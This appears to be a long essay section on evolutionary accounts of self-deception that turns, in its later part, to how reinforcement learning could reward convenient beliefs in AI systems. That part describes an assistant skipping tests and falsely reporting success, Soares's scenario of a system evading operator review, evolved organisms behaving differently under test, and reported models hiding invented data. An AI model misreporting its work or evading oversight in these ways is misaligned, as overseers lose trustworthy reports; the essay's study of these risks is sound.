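If people avoid information to spare their conscience, conscience may also matter to liars. Ryan McKay, Danica Mijović-Prelec and Dražen Prelec made this objection to von Hippel and Trivers's 2011 article, which they thought neglected the moral discomfort of lying. A car seller might convince himself that the gearbox is sound because he would feel guilty about lying, even if no buyer could detect the lie from his face.

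Without guilt, a seller did better to believe his own lie when (k − b)(G + L) > C, that is, when the benefit of being caught less often exceeded the harm done by the false belief. If each deliberate lie also costs the seller an amount M in guilt, the condition becomes:

(k − b)(G + L) + M > C

A seller can now benefit from believing a false claim even if buyers catch believers as often as knowing liars, provided that guilt over lying would hurt the seller more than the false belief does. This matters because experiments on lying suggest that believers and knowing liars are caught at similar rates.

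But M measures the seller's discomfort, which affects natural selection only through what it makes him do. In the earlier example of faint cues, a deliberate lie was worth 4.5 and a sincere one 5, before subtracting C. Suppose the seller's guilt outweighs the 4.5, so he keeps quiet about the gearbox and gets nothing. Believing his story would then bring him 5 instead of 0, and selection could favour it whenever C is below 5, compared with 0.5 without guilt.

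Selection could also have made him less prone to guilt, which would bring him 4.5 without any false belief. Pinker's argument for changing the decision rule applies here too. The moral-cost account therefore works only if guilt is useful in other ways, for example by keeping people from cheating friends who would abandon them. A false belief might then let a person avoid guilt on one occasion without making him less prone to it on others.

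Defenders of the original theory can reply that a belief that spares a liar guilt would also spare him the nervousness that might give him away, so moral comfort and persuasion would not be rival explanations. The reply is reasonable, but by this reasoning guilt matters to selection only to the extent that listeners notice it, and they seem to notice very little.

The two accounts also predict different behavior when people have nobody to persuade. Self-deception should weaken if it serves only to fool others, but if it also eases guilt, people should still use it in private, as dictators in double-blind experiments appear to do. That evidence is indirect, because a dictator who doesn't press the button tells no lie. Schwardmann and van der Weele found no sign that the Munich contestants, who could lie to their employers, deceived themselves to ease guilt.

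### Strangers, anonymity and a dollar

A dictator usually gives up $1 to be generous to a stranger who will never find out who she is. Anonymity helps separate concern for self-image from fear of punishment, but it also removes most of what would have made an excuse useful to our ancestors. They lived among people they knew, who could remember a grievance and often tell whether someone had deliberately avoided finding something out. A man who shared tainted meat might have gained a lot from being able to say he had not known, but nothing if everyone knew he could have smelled it.

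Molho and colleagues found wilful ignorance in more than one region of the world, which partly answers the complaint, reported by Big Think, that most participants in the meta-analysis came from Europe and the United States. Researchers have also studied wilful ignorance outside the laboratory, though Grossman and Hua note that a recent study of meat-eaters had mixed results.

The rate of ignorance ranged from 16 to 73 per cent in the 14 studies for which Grossman and Hua could find it. Experiments with Norwegian participants and games based on trust have not found the usual effect. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* (She and Sanfey, 2023), which recruited people of various ages online, did not find it either. Small changes in how experimenters word the offer of information can also make a large difference. Either an inherited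 tendency or a habit learned from seeing which excuses work could depend on circumstances in this way.

People can also use ignorance to guard against their own selfishness. Grossman and Hua cite experiments in which some participants chose not to learn how much generosity would cost them, apparently to avoid temptation, much like players who leave the envelope sealed to show that they can be trusted. Grossman and Hua describe this behavior as rare and easily disrupted.

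To find out whether excuses could have mattered to selection, researchers would have to follow people who deal with one another repeatedly and can do each other real harm. They would need to know whether people who avoid learning if their actions cause harm keep more of their friends and partners than those who do harm knowingly, and how quickly others stop accepting the excuse. In Bartling and colleagues' study, third parties judged a single decision by a stranger, so they had no earlier excuses to compare it with.

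## Adaptation or by-product

A habit can be useful without having evolved for its usefulness. Reading helps people, but writing is too recent for natural selection to have built a faculty for it. Self-deception is an adaptation only if it exists because it helped earlier generations reproduce. Trivers sometimes assumed that it did. When Cook, in *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, asked him whether self-deception is ever positive, he answered that it obviously had to have been. He was inferring a past benefit from the fact that people deceive themselves now, and critics dispute that inference.

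### What selection requires

The benefit must have exceeded the costs in the conditions in which our ancestors lived. People must also have differed in the trait for genetic reasons, as the equation that animal breeders use makes plain:

R = h²S

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, predicts how much selection changes the average of a trait in one generation. S is the difference between the average for parents, weighted by their number of offspring, and the average for the population. The heritability, h², is roughly the share of the differences between people that they can pass on genetically, and R is the resulting change in the next generation. Suppose overconfident people have more children, so that parents average 4 points more overconfident than the population. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation will be 1.2 points more overconfident. If people differ only in learned habits,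 h² is zero and so is R, however much overconfidence helps. Low heritability today would not rule out adaptation, because past selection may have removed most of the genetic differences between people.

A harmful trait can also spread by accompanying a useful one. If selective attention adds 5 units to a person's reproductive success and the self-deception it makes possible subtracts 1, people with both traits do better by 4 units than people with neither. Self-deception may then become universal without ever having helped anyone. The strongest evidence that it is an adaptation is therefore a feature we would not expect under rival explanations, such as a bias that appears when there is someone to fool and fades afterwards.

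### Van Leeuwen's five traits

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception* (2007), argued that self-deception is a by-product. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had called by-product traits spandrels, after the tapering triangles that unavoidably form between the arches when a dome is built on them.

Van Leeuwen first criticizes Trivers's version. He imagines an early human who tells a companion that there is no food by the river when there is. If he knows he is lying, he can eat all of it himself, but if he believes what he says, he stays away and gets nothing, when honesty would have got him half. To help him, the false belief would have to last only as long as the lie was useful, and Van Leeuwen thinks real self-deception is nothing like that.

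He adds that people deceive themselves even when they have nobody to fool. A nervous quarterback persuades himself that his coach will not be angry if he plays badly, because the thought steadies him. He may even want others to think the coach is harsh so that they pity him. Other self-deceivers convince only themselves. In a 1999 study by Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross, students' predictions about their own romances were more optimistic and less accurate than those of their roommates and parents.

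These examples are weaker objections than Van Leeuwen supposes. In the example of the food by the river, acting on the false belief is very harmful, and von Hippel and Trivers's argument for self-deception applies only where the harm is small. The students' roommates were the wrong audience, since the person worth convincing was the partner. The quarterback example is harder to answer, because his belief influences only himself.

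Van Leeuwen's best objection is that self-deception is unlikely to be an adaptation for deceiving others, however much our ancestors varied. If they varied widely, some could lie as well as the self-deceivers while still knowing the truth, and those people should have outcompeted them. If they varied little, a form of self-deception targeted closely enough to be useful is unlikely to have arisen at all. A defender can reply that lying knowingly never became safe because listeners kept getting better at detecting lies. But that reply depends on there being strong cues to deception, and research on lie detection has found faint ones.

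In place of a special faculty, Van Leeuwen proposes five ordinary features of the mind:

- People avoid discomfort, including the mental kind.
- They attend to some evidence and ignore the rest.
- Their beliefs support one another, so a few awkward facts seldom overturn them.
- They prefer whatever makes their beliefs simpler overall.
- They sense that some beliefs help to make themselves true, as when confidence helps someone jump a ditch.

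Van Leeuwen's example is Bob, whose girlfriend is about to leave him. Bob finds the signs of this upsetting, so his attention drifts to the few encouraging ones, and he concludes that all is well. Nothing in this process had to evolve for deception. In a later paper, Van Leeuwen calls it ironic that the traits behind self-deception are themselves rational. A mind that gave equal attention to all evidence would learn a lot about things that did not matter to it. He cites experimental support for four of the five traits, but found none for the preference for simplicity.

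Van Leeuwen also objects that a module built for self-deception would have to represent the truth, detect when a falsehood would be useful, and supply one to the rest of the mind. It would be odd for such a module to mislead people about their hairlines and their favourite team's prospects. This objection counts against the theory as Trivers put it in 2000, but much less against the 2011 article, in which von Hippel and Trivers explain self-deception by biased search, attention and memory, much as Van Leeuwen does. The remaining dispute is whether selection adjusted these ordinary processes because the resulting errors helped people deal with others.

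Van Leeuwen allows that self-deception may have begun as a by-product and persisted because its benefits kept selection from removing it. He himself conjectures that it does more harm than good but is too entangled with useful traits to disappear. He also notes that deceiving others may lead to self-deception, whereas Trivers holds that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A deceiver who gathers one-sided evidence for his story may come to believe it, as may have happened to the people paid to praise a man they had watched on video.

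### False beliefs with other uses

In *The evolution of misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett set conditions for counting a false belief as a product of selection. The belief must have helped regularly, so a hunter's mistake about the day that happens to save him from a flood does not qualify. It must be more than a policy of acting boldly or cautiously, which a person could follow while believing the truth. And the false belief itself must have helped, rather than being a side effect of a belief-forming system that was useful for other reasons.

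McKay and Dennett concluded that, of the candidates they examined, only positive illusions met these conditions. These are the mildly flattering views people hold of their abilities, their control over events and their future. This conclusion supports Trivers less than it may seem to, because the benefits usually claimed for positive illusions, such as better health and greater persistence, do not depend on deceiving anyone else.

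Van Leeuwen doubts even these benefits. Trivers had relied on the psychologist Shelley Taylor's finding that people with flattering views of themselves tend to be happier, but Van Leeuwen suspects that happiness produces the flattering views. He argues that a cheerful woman who is told she is only an average driver will be disappointed for a while but remain cheerful. *Self-deception’s adaptive value* defends the benefit by appealing to the winner effect, the tendency of animals that have won one contest to win the next. The parallel is loose, because a win may make an animal bolder without giving it any false belief, and a win is also real evidence of strength.

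In a 2011 comment on von Hippel and Trivers, the psychologist Louisa Egan argued that the direct benefits of self-deception to the individual are enough for it to have evolved, whether or not it helps anyone deceive others. She disagrees with Trivers, who wrote in 2000 that the prospects of explaining self-deception in a solitary organism seem "difficult, if not hopeless".

In *Socially Adaptive Belief* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Williams argues that people unconsciously form beliefs partly according to how others will reward or punish them for holding them. For example, a villager whose neighbours shun anyone who doubts the founder's miracles gains by believing in them. He has no lie to hide from his neighbours, since they want him to believe. Williams uses the idea to explain positive illusions and why people judge political evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their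 own side.

Pinker's objection also applies here, because the villager could profess the miracles while privately doubting them. Real belief helps him more than pretending only if neighbours can spot insincerity or if years of pretending are a strain. Both are more plausible in a village than in a brief encounter with a buyer, because neighbours see one another in unguarded moments and a doubter has to keep up the pretence every day.

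Hugo Mercier, also commenting in 2011, questioned whether the biases von Hippel and Trivers had collected are aimed at self-deception. He thought the biases were by-products of people's tendency to flatter themselves and look for arguments on their own side, and of their poor access to their unconscious minds.

### Who pays

Every adaptive account must weigh the benefits of self-deception against the harm it does. False beliefs lead to bad decisions, and Humphrey worried that people who cannot see their own deceit will miss it in others. A self-deceiver also loses the chance to apologise. A seller who knows he lied about the gearbox can confess and refund part of the price before the buyer tells her friends. One who believes his story will keep defending it, and the buyer may take each defence for another lie. If people forgive honest mistakes only once someone admits them, self-deceivers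 may not get the leniency that self-deception was supposed to earn them.

Self-deception may also benefit someone other than the self-deceiver. Trivers suggested that selection has strengthened the parental voice inside a child's head because this benefits the parent. Suppose a boy can do something that lowers his own fitness by 3 units and raises his full brother's by 4. His mother is equally related to both sons, so she gains if he does it. The boy shares only half his genes with his brother, so his brother's gain is worth 2 units to him, less than the 3 he loses. If he believes that such sacrifices are in his own interest, he is mistaken, and his mother benefits. Van Leeuwen objects that Trivers is describing inner conflict, not self-deception. That seems right unless the boy has good evidence that his mother is wrong and wants to believe her anyway.

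Trivers told Cook that American planners made no sensible preparations for the period after the capture of Baghdad in 2003, because planning would have drawn attention to costs they wished to play down. If he is right, the planners withheld deliberation, which made the war easier to win support for, and much of the harm fell on soldiers and Iraqis who had no part in the decision.

### The crash of Flight 90

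Trivers's best-known example of ruinous self-deception is the crash of Air Florida Flight 90, which took off from Washington in heavy snow on 13 January 1982, hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people. Later that year, Trivers and Huey Newton, a co-founder of the Black Panther Party, published an analysis of the cockpit recording. They described a captain who shut out signs of danger and a copilot who noticed them but did not press his concerns.

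The historian of science Peter Galison describes the delays before take-off. A ground operator finished spraying the plane with de-icing fluid by 3.10 p.m. and found its surfaces clear. The captain ran the engines in reverse for about a minute but failed to free the plane from the snow. A tug pulled it out at 3.35, and it joined the queue in seventeenth place. When it took off shortly before four o'clock, snow had been falling on it for three-quarters of an hour since the last spraying.

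Federal investigators blamed the crew for not switching on the engines' anti-ice system, which caused a gauge to show more thrust than the engines were producing. They also blamed the captain for deciding to take off with snow or ice on the wings, and for not abandoning the take-off when the copilot, who was flying the plane, told him that the readings looked wrong.

This record supports part of Trivers and Newton's reading, since the captain received a warning in time to act on it and dismissed it. But Van Leeuwen defines a self-deceiver as someone whose desire leads him to believe something he would normally reject on the same evidence, and the recording cannot show that desire caused the captain's belief. He was looking at a gauge that wrongly indicated enough thrust, which gave him an honest reason to think all was well. The investigators also mentioned the crew's limited experience of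 flying jets in winter, so the captain may have been too inexperienced to understand what the copilot's doubts implied.

Discover's *Lying to yourself helps you lie to others* instead describes the pilot himself noticing the troubling instruments and refusing to believe them. In this version, nobody knows why he did so, but some kind of deception was clearly involved. This makes the crash look much more like self-deception than it was, because it turns a disagreement between two men into a conflict within one man's mind. A failure of communication between a junior officer and his superior is a different problem, which airlines can address by training copilots to speak up.

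Even if the captain did deceive himself, the crash shows only the harm self-deception can do. Trivers could say that brushing aside doubts usually helps a leader impress his subordinates but is fatal when the problem is ice. To test this, researchers would need to know how often captains dismiss a copilot's worry and turn out to be right. Trivers noticed Flight 90 because it ended in disaster, so it cannot show how often that happens.

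### Small and plausible fictions

Von Hippel and Trivers address the harm self-deception can cause by arguing that people keep their self-deceptions modest. Small exaggerations do little harm and other people may accept them, but large ones invite ridicule. They cite an experiment in which Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch blended photographs of participants with more attractive or less attractive faces. When asked to pick out their real photograph, participants tended to choose a version that made them somewhat more attractive, but not dramatically so.

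The theory that people deceive themselves to better deceive others can explain why their biases are small if the harm from exaggerating grows faster than the gain. This explanation is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Suppose that exaggerating by x points brings a gain of gx and a harm of cx². The best exaggeration is then g/(2c). If g is 1, a person should overrate herself by 10 points when c is 0.05 and by 2 points when c is 0.25. Nobody has measured g or c in ancestral conditions, so almost any small bias can be called the right size after the fact. Kunda's view that people need a reasonable-looking justification for what they wish to believe also predicts small biases, and it doesn't require an audience to fool.

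The theory would be easier to falsify if its defenders said in advance how the bias should change. The bias should shrink when errors have worse consequences and when claims are easy to check. The second prediction is more useful, provided that the experimenter changes only what listeners can check and not the speaker's own evidence. Kunda's account gives no obvious reason for the speaker's private belief to change in that case.

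### Modesty in East Asia

If selection favoured a flattering self-image in all humans, people in every culture should have one. The psychologist Heine (2011), in *Evolutionary explanations need to account for cultural variation*, objected that self-enhancement varies across cultures far more than von Hippel and Trivers had acknowledged. They had cited a finding by Lowell Gaertner and colleagues that Taiwanese people rate themselves too highly on the traits they personally value, which would mean that East Asians flatter themselves as Westerners do, but about different things. Heine answered that the evidence as a whole does not support this. He proposed that self-enhancement helps people where others value confidence above harmonious relationships, and harms them where harmony comes first.

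Von Hippel and Trivers did not think that cultural differences called for a major change to their theory. Their position is defensible, because the theory concerns whatever impression benefits a person. In a society that rewards modesty, people should therefore sincerely underrate themselves. Heine's evidence is harder to reconcile with the view that positive illusions evolved because they keep people healthy and hard-working, since those benefits should not depend on what a culture admires.

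A theory that accounts for boasting in some cultures and modesty in others needs independent evidence of what each society rewards. A simpler rival explanation is that children learn which self-descriptions win approval. Studying people who move between these cultures could help. If their private estimates of their own ability, made when they were paid for accuracy, shifted towards the local ideal within a few years, the change would be too fast for genetic evolution. It could still reflect an evolved sensitivity to social reward, so the result would be better evidence of how flexible the bias is than of where it came from.

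### A mind that hides what it knows

By-product accounts would be harder to defend if self-deception proved elaborate. In 2016 the philosophers Eric Funkhouser and David Barrett argued that it sometimes is. They rejected the view that self-deception is merely motivated bias, and proposed unconscious processes that retain the truth, pursue the goal of hiding it, and change tactics as circumstances change. They drew on psychological research suggesting that the unconscious mind is more flexible than many philosophers and psychologists had assumed.

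Paul Doody replied in 2017 that the research von Hippel and Trivers cited does not establish self-deception of this kind, which requires the same person to show all of these features at once, in the service of the same deception. In one experiment they cited, for example, Jeffrey Green and colleagues found that people had trouble recalling unflattering feedback about themselves but could recognise it when they saw it again. The feedback was evidently still in memory, but this does not show that it was being used to guide a deception, because people often recognise things they cannot recall, such as telephone numbers and the names of minor actors.

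Stronger evidence would come from someone who sincerely denied a fact yet avoided exactly the situations that would expose it, even when an experimenter changed which situations those were. A general dislike of bad news could explain why a seller avoids mechanics, but it could not easily explain why he also starts avoiding hills on the day a hill becomes the only place the fault would show. Bob's drifting attention would not be enough to explain such precise avoidance, though the avoidance would not prove that the process evolved to deceive others.

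### Where the accounts part company

All these accounts predict that people will believe flattering falsehoods, so more examples of such beliefs will not show which account is right. The accounts differ in when they predict the bias will grow or shrink.

| Account | The bias should be strongest | The bias should weaken |
|---|---|---|
| von Hippel and Trivers: hiding deceit | Before a suspicious audience that can read the speaker's manner | When nobody is listening or manner cannot show |
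| Egan: direct benefit | When optimism helps a person cope or persist | When optimism no longer helps |
| Williams: social reward | On beliefs that others approve of holding | When approval stops |
| Van Leeuwen: by-product | On old beliefs that support many others | When contrary evidence is impossible to ignore |

The Munich experiments offer some support to each side. Participants overrated themselves even when they expected no interview, which is consistent with Egan and Van Leeuwen's views. Expecting an interview increased the bias, which is consistent with the views of von Hippel and Trivers or Williams. However, the overrating without an interview could also be a social habit, formed by living among others, that people keep up even in a private cubicle.

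A better test would have everyone prepare the same false case for the same reward, so that they all collected the same one-sided arguments. Half would expect to present it face to face, and half in a typed message that could not reveal their manner. If self-deception serves to hide deception cues, those expecting to meet the audience should convince themselves more, whereas the two groups should end up equally convinced if it is a by-product of preparing an argument. Repeating the experiment with identical and fraternal twins would show whether genes help explain why people differ in this response. None of the persuasion studies has tested this.

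## How training could favour convenient beliefs in AI systems

Nobody can measure what self-deception did for our ancestors, but a company that trains an AI system chooses the selection criterion and can record every score. If a system scores better when it stays ignorant of something, Trivers's reasoning suggests that training should favour that ignorance.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them by reinforcement learning. The model receives a task and writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. A grader scores the result, and the score is the reward. The grader may be a person, a program or another language model that reads a transcript of the work, as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains. Training then adjusts the model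 to make whatever led to high scores more likely.

### From listeners to graders

An AI system could learn in training to avoid unwelcome information, like the seller who puts off having his gearbox checked. For example, a coding assistant might have to report whether a program it has written works, and its graders might prefer good news. If on some tasks it skips the tests that might reveal a fault, reports that the program works and scores well, training makes it more likely to skip the tests next time.

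The assistant may end up with a convenient belief, one it holds because holding or voicing it is rewarded, regardless of the evidence. "Belief" here means information inside the model that guides its behaviour, and does not imply that the model is conscious.

| Human argument | Counterpart in training | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| A listener who may be deceived | The grader | Developers can replace the grader |
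| Reproductive success | Reward | Models do not reproduce; training adjusts them directly |
| Signs of lying in face and voice | Written reasoning that contradicts the answer | Models have no known fear of being caught, and developers can hide the reasoning from the grader |
| Harm from acting on a false belief | A low score when the falsehood comes out | If nobody discovers the falsehood, the score does not fall |

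Two of von Hippel and Trivers's four kinds of deception cue, nervousness and the effort to hide it, have no obvious counterpart in a model. But a model's written reasoning can reveal much more than a human face does. If the model writes that a test failed and then reports success, anyone who reads both can see the contradiction. Models have limited control over this text, much like a human liar who cannot control his voice, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats this as reassuring for safety.

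The difference shown in the last row of the table makes convenient beliefs easier to produce in a model than in a person. A person also suffers from acting on a false belief, whereas training penalises one only if it lowers the model's score, so even a small advantage in reward could be enough to favour it. However, developers can notice the problem and change the reward, which nobody could do for our ancestors.

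### When not testing scores better

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant's programs work 60 per cent of the time. A claim that a program works scores 1, or −1 if the grader discovers that the claim is false. An honest report of failure scores 0.3. Testing a program doesn't reduce the score, and the result is always right. The grader catches a false claim with probability q, by comparing it with what the program does.

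An assistant that always tests and reports honestly earns 0.6 × 1 plus 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.72 on average. One that never tests and always claims success earns 1 when the program works. When it does not work, the assistant earns 1 with probability 1 − q and −1 with probability q. Its average is therefore:

0.6 + 0.4(1 − 2q) = 1 − 0.8q

Never testing scores higher than always testing, which averages 0.72, whenever q, the chance that graders catch a false claim, is below 0.35. If graders catch one false claim in five, never testing scores 0.84. An assistant that tests half its programs will then average 0.78. Its untested answers score 0.06 above that average, so training makes them more likely. As the assistant stops testing, its average score rises from 0.72 to 0.84, while the share of its reports that are false rises from zero to 40 per cent. A developer who watched only the average score would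 think the assistant was improving.

Bénabou and Tirole describe people's motivated beliefs as a trade-off between accuracy and desirability that depends on the stakes. The assistant's habit would also depend on the stakes. If graders caught half of all false claims, never testing would earn only 0.60, so training would favour testing.

By Good's theorem, skipping a free test gives no advantage to an assistant that is free to lie, because it can run the test, see the failure and claim success anyway, which also earns 1 − 0.8q. Ignorance does better than lying only if something lowers the expected reward for a knowing lie. Suppose that the grader also reads the assistant's reasoning, and catches half of the false claims when the reasoning shows a failed test but still only a fifth when the assistant has not run the test.

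| What the assistant does | Grader sees only the answer | Grader also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and reports honestly | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Tests but always claims success | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Never tests and always claims success | 0.84 | 0.84 |

If trainers read an assistant's reasoning, lying becomes a worse strategy than honesty, but ignorance remains better than both. Penalising statements that the assistant has reason to know are false would have the same effect, much as a car seller who would feel guilty about lying has a reason not to have the gearbox checked.

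### Christiano and Soares

In *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) argued that a strong desire to look good and a limited ability to lie can explain many apparent cognitive biases. He thought people's conscious beliefs are not mostly optimised to track reality. He was writing about humans, but the right-hand column of the table shows the same two conditions, since good news earns more reward and the grader often catches knowing lies.

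The essay's title is too strong as a prediction about training, because a system that cannot lie successfully may become honest instead. In the example, making lies harder favours honesty if graders catch more than 35 per cent of the claims that the assistant never tested, and ignorance if they catch less than that.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a different argument in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), addressed to researchers who hope to make AI systems honest by training against every hint of deception. He imagines a system that such training has left with a mechanism that shuts down any thought leading towards deception. The system sends experiments to a biology laboratory, where the operators stop to review long sets of instructions, which delays them. Thinking about this review is a step towards deceiving the operators, so the mechanism blocks that thought.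 The system sees only that long instructions bring delays, and wrongly infers a small risk that the laboratory will seize up for 200 years.

It therefore treats the delays as a technical fault. Using general problem-solving habits, none of them deceptive in itself, it eventually finds a way of sending instructions that attracts less review. The operators lose some oversight, although the system never considered deceiving them. Soares concludes that "deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts". Misleading the operators helps the system reach its objectives whether or not it thinks about doing so, and a good problem-solver tends to find whatever helps. Developers could not train away the system's general habits without making it useless.

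The blocked thought is a case of withheld deliberation, because the system has evidence about the delays but cannot draw the obvious conclusion. The developers created this ignorance to try to prevent deception, whereas in Trivers's account the seller's ignorance spread because it helped him deceive. The system's ignorance is also unstable, since later in the story it notices that its thoughts stall on certain topics and starts to investigate why.

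An anecdote in *Thoughts on solving deep deception* shows that selection can produce misleading behaviour without any thinking, and so without any deceptive thoughts to detect. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated, so he measured each mutant in a test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in the test environment and faster elsewhere.

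Some writers would not call this deception. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* uses the word only for knowingly giving someone false or misleading information. The operators are misled either way, as with Vrij's objection about sincere sellers. But the definition affects the remedy, because a developer who looks only for knowing deception will miss both Ofria's organisms and the assistant that never tests.

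Soares calls his story unlikely and too specific. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, commenting on a draft, objected that people who want honest AI mostly hope to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, rather than simply penalise deceptive behaviour. He also asked why the system would find such an elaborate solution before a more mundane one. Soares answered that he had met researchers at major laboratories who thought penalising deception might well be enough. He added that training for faithful reports faces a similar difficulty, because a system can understand its own workings without an objective that favours reporting them.

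General intelligence could also work in favour of honesty. If a system's goals included not misleading people, it could use the same problem-solving habits to find and fix plans that would mislead them. *Thoughts on solving deep deception* accepts that success would then depend on how capable the system was, but expects such goals to be hard to instil. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models recommended honesty more often when they reasoned for longer, so more reasoning does not always lead to deception. Soares's argument gives good reason to doubt that penalising deceptive thoughts is enough, but how often the failure would occur depends partly on how much a system's tasks reward misleading results.

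### What reward changes inside a model

Reward depends on a model's output, so reward alone cannot distinguish between internal processes that lead to the same answer. When the assistant wrongly reports that a program works, any of the following may have happened.

| What happened | What the model represents | Comparison with its answer |
|---|---|---|
| It found the fault but reported success | A faulty program | The answer contradicts what the model represents |
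| It never ran the test | A 60 per cent chance that the program works | The answer is too confident |
| It ran the test but misread the result | A working program | The two agree |

The difference matters to researchers who try to read a model's internal states, for example by training a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a statement is true. If the assistant found the fault, as the two-representation account would suggest, a good reading could reveal that it knew. If it never ran the test, it has no hidden knowledge of the fault, though a reading might show that it was less sure than it claimed. If it misread the result, even a perfect reading would show only its mistaken belief.

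Pinker's objection that selection should change decision rules and leave beliefs accurate bears on whether training is more likely to produce false representations or only false reports. An assistant that has to repair programs as well as report on them needs to represent their faults correctly. Training on both tasks should therefore favour accurate representations, perhaps with a habit of misreporting them. A false representation is more likely to survive if the model never needs the information again, or if training penalises only answers that contradict what the model represents. Developers who want to rely on readings of a model's internal representations therefore have a reason not to use those readings in the reward.

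Some of the incidents OpenAI has disclosed look like knowing concealment. In one, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user, so it had evidently registered that the data were missing. Other cases are less clear. OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A false report does not show whether the model had kept track of its actions correctly.

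Researchers also cannot settle what a model believed by asking it afterwards. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, models had to work out whether one entity could contact another under a set of rules. The researchers then asked a simpler question, meant to reveal what the model had really believed. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the later answer does not establish what the model believed when it gave the earlier one. The model may get the simpler question right because it is simpler.

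Written reasoning is a better record, because the model produces it before the answer, but training can affect it too. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that motivated reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. A one-sided argument in the written reasoning may reflect a false belief, or the model may represent the truth accurately and still justify the answer that training rewarded.

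### Changing the reward

Soares sees two ways to prevent the kind of deception he describes. Developers can ensure that misleading people never helps a system reach its objectives, or they can ensure that its thoughts never combine in ways that exploit any advantage from misleading people. He thinks most people who expect honesty to be easy are relying on the second, which would require a deep understanding of how the system thinks. Changing the reward is closer to the first, but it removes the advantage from training scores, whereas Soares is concerned with whatever objectives the system has acquired by the end of training.

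The most direct change is to score claims against outcomes more often. In the example, raising q above 35 per cent is enough. If graders can catch only 20 per cent of false claims, the developer can instead lower the score for a detected falsehood from −1 to below −2.5, or raise the score for an honest report of failure from 0.3 to above 0.6. However, a heavier penalty also punishes an assistant that tested carefully and made a mistake, and a higher score for admitting failure weakens the incentive to write programs that work.

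Ofria solved his problem in a similar way. He monitored the organisms continuously and removed any that began to replicate faster than their ancestors, which was the outcome he cared about. But replication is easy to measure. A grader can run a program within seconds, but it may take years to learn whether advice about a pension was sound. When outcomes take a long time to appear, q will be low and convenient beliefs will be harder to discourage.

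Another remedy is to reward an assistant for being calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, the assistant could give a probability that its program works. The grader would then award 1 minus the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't.

| What the assistant does | Average score |
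|---|---|
| Tests, then states 100% or 0% | 1.00 |
| Does not test, states 60% | 0.76 |
| Does not test, states 100% | 0.60 |

Under this rule, an assistant does better by testing the program, and one that has not tested it does best to admit its uncertainty. The grader could find out whether the program works in a random one in ten tasks and give every other answer the same fixed score. Testing would then be worth only 0.024 more per task than an honest guess, but it would still be the better choice. The original reward failed because it gave full marks to unverified good news. The new rule rewards only knowing whether a program works, so the developer would need a separate reward for writing good programs. Graders who find doubt irritating would also have to apply the rule anyway.

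Developers can also keep graders from scoring the reasoning. OpenAI described this practice in its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that under the guidelines automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines also call for cleaning up training data, not rewarding models for high scores gained in unintended ways, and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test. Safety cases are structured arguments that engineers use to show that an aircraft or a nuclear plant is safe, and OpenAI called rigorous ones an aspiration.

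The earlier table shows why it helps to hide the reasoning from the grader. When the grader reads it, an assistant that records a failed test and then lies scores 0.24 less than one that never tests, so training discourages it from recording the failure. That difference disappears if the grader sees only the answer, and the reasoning is then more likely to remain useful to people who monitor the model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI gives the example of a model that is easier to monitor because it states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat.

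But hiding the reasoning from graders does not make honesty the highest-scoring option. In the example, lying and not testing both still score 0.84, compared with 0.72 for honest reports, so developers would also have to change how they score answers. It is also easy to expose the reasoning by mistake. According to Redwood Research's review, graders had access to the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and Anthropic had made the same mistake. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made its models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

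A company may be reluctant to spend time and money on these precautions if its rivals do not. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, with a first threshold that depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To detect convenient beliefs, monitors would have to look for missing work as well as lies. If an assistant claims that its program works without ever testing it, the record will contain no bad result, but it will show that no test was run.

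## What experiments on language models show

It is harder to observe what a model believes than to observe that it skipped a test. A false report may come from a false belief, from indifference to the truth, or from reasoning biased towards a rewarded answer. Experiments have found evidence of biased reasoning and of claims that diverge from what a model was told, but it is much harder to show that a model holds a false belief because the belief is rewarded.

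### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (October 2025), Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, it advised on a choice, and they rewarded it for always recommending the same kind of option, such as an immediate payoff over a larger delayed one. The reward did not depend on how well the model reasoned.

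After each round of training, Howe and Carroll gave the model about 60 new cases, along with written principles that called for the opposite of the behaviour they had rewarded. As training continued, the model followed the principles less often and explained the violations away. One model, instructed to favour long-term benefit, recommended the immediate payoff. One reason it gave was "I may not even need it in a year".

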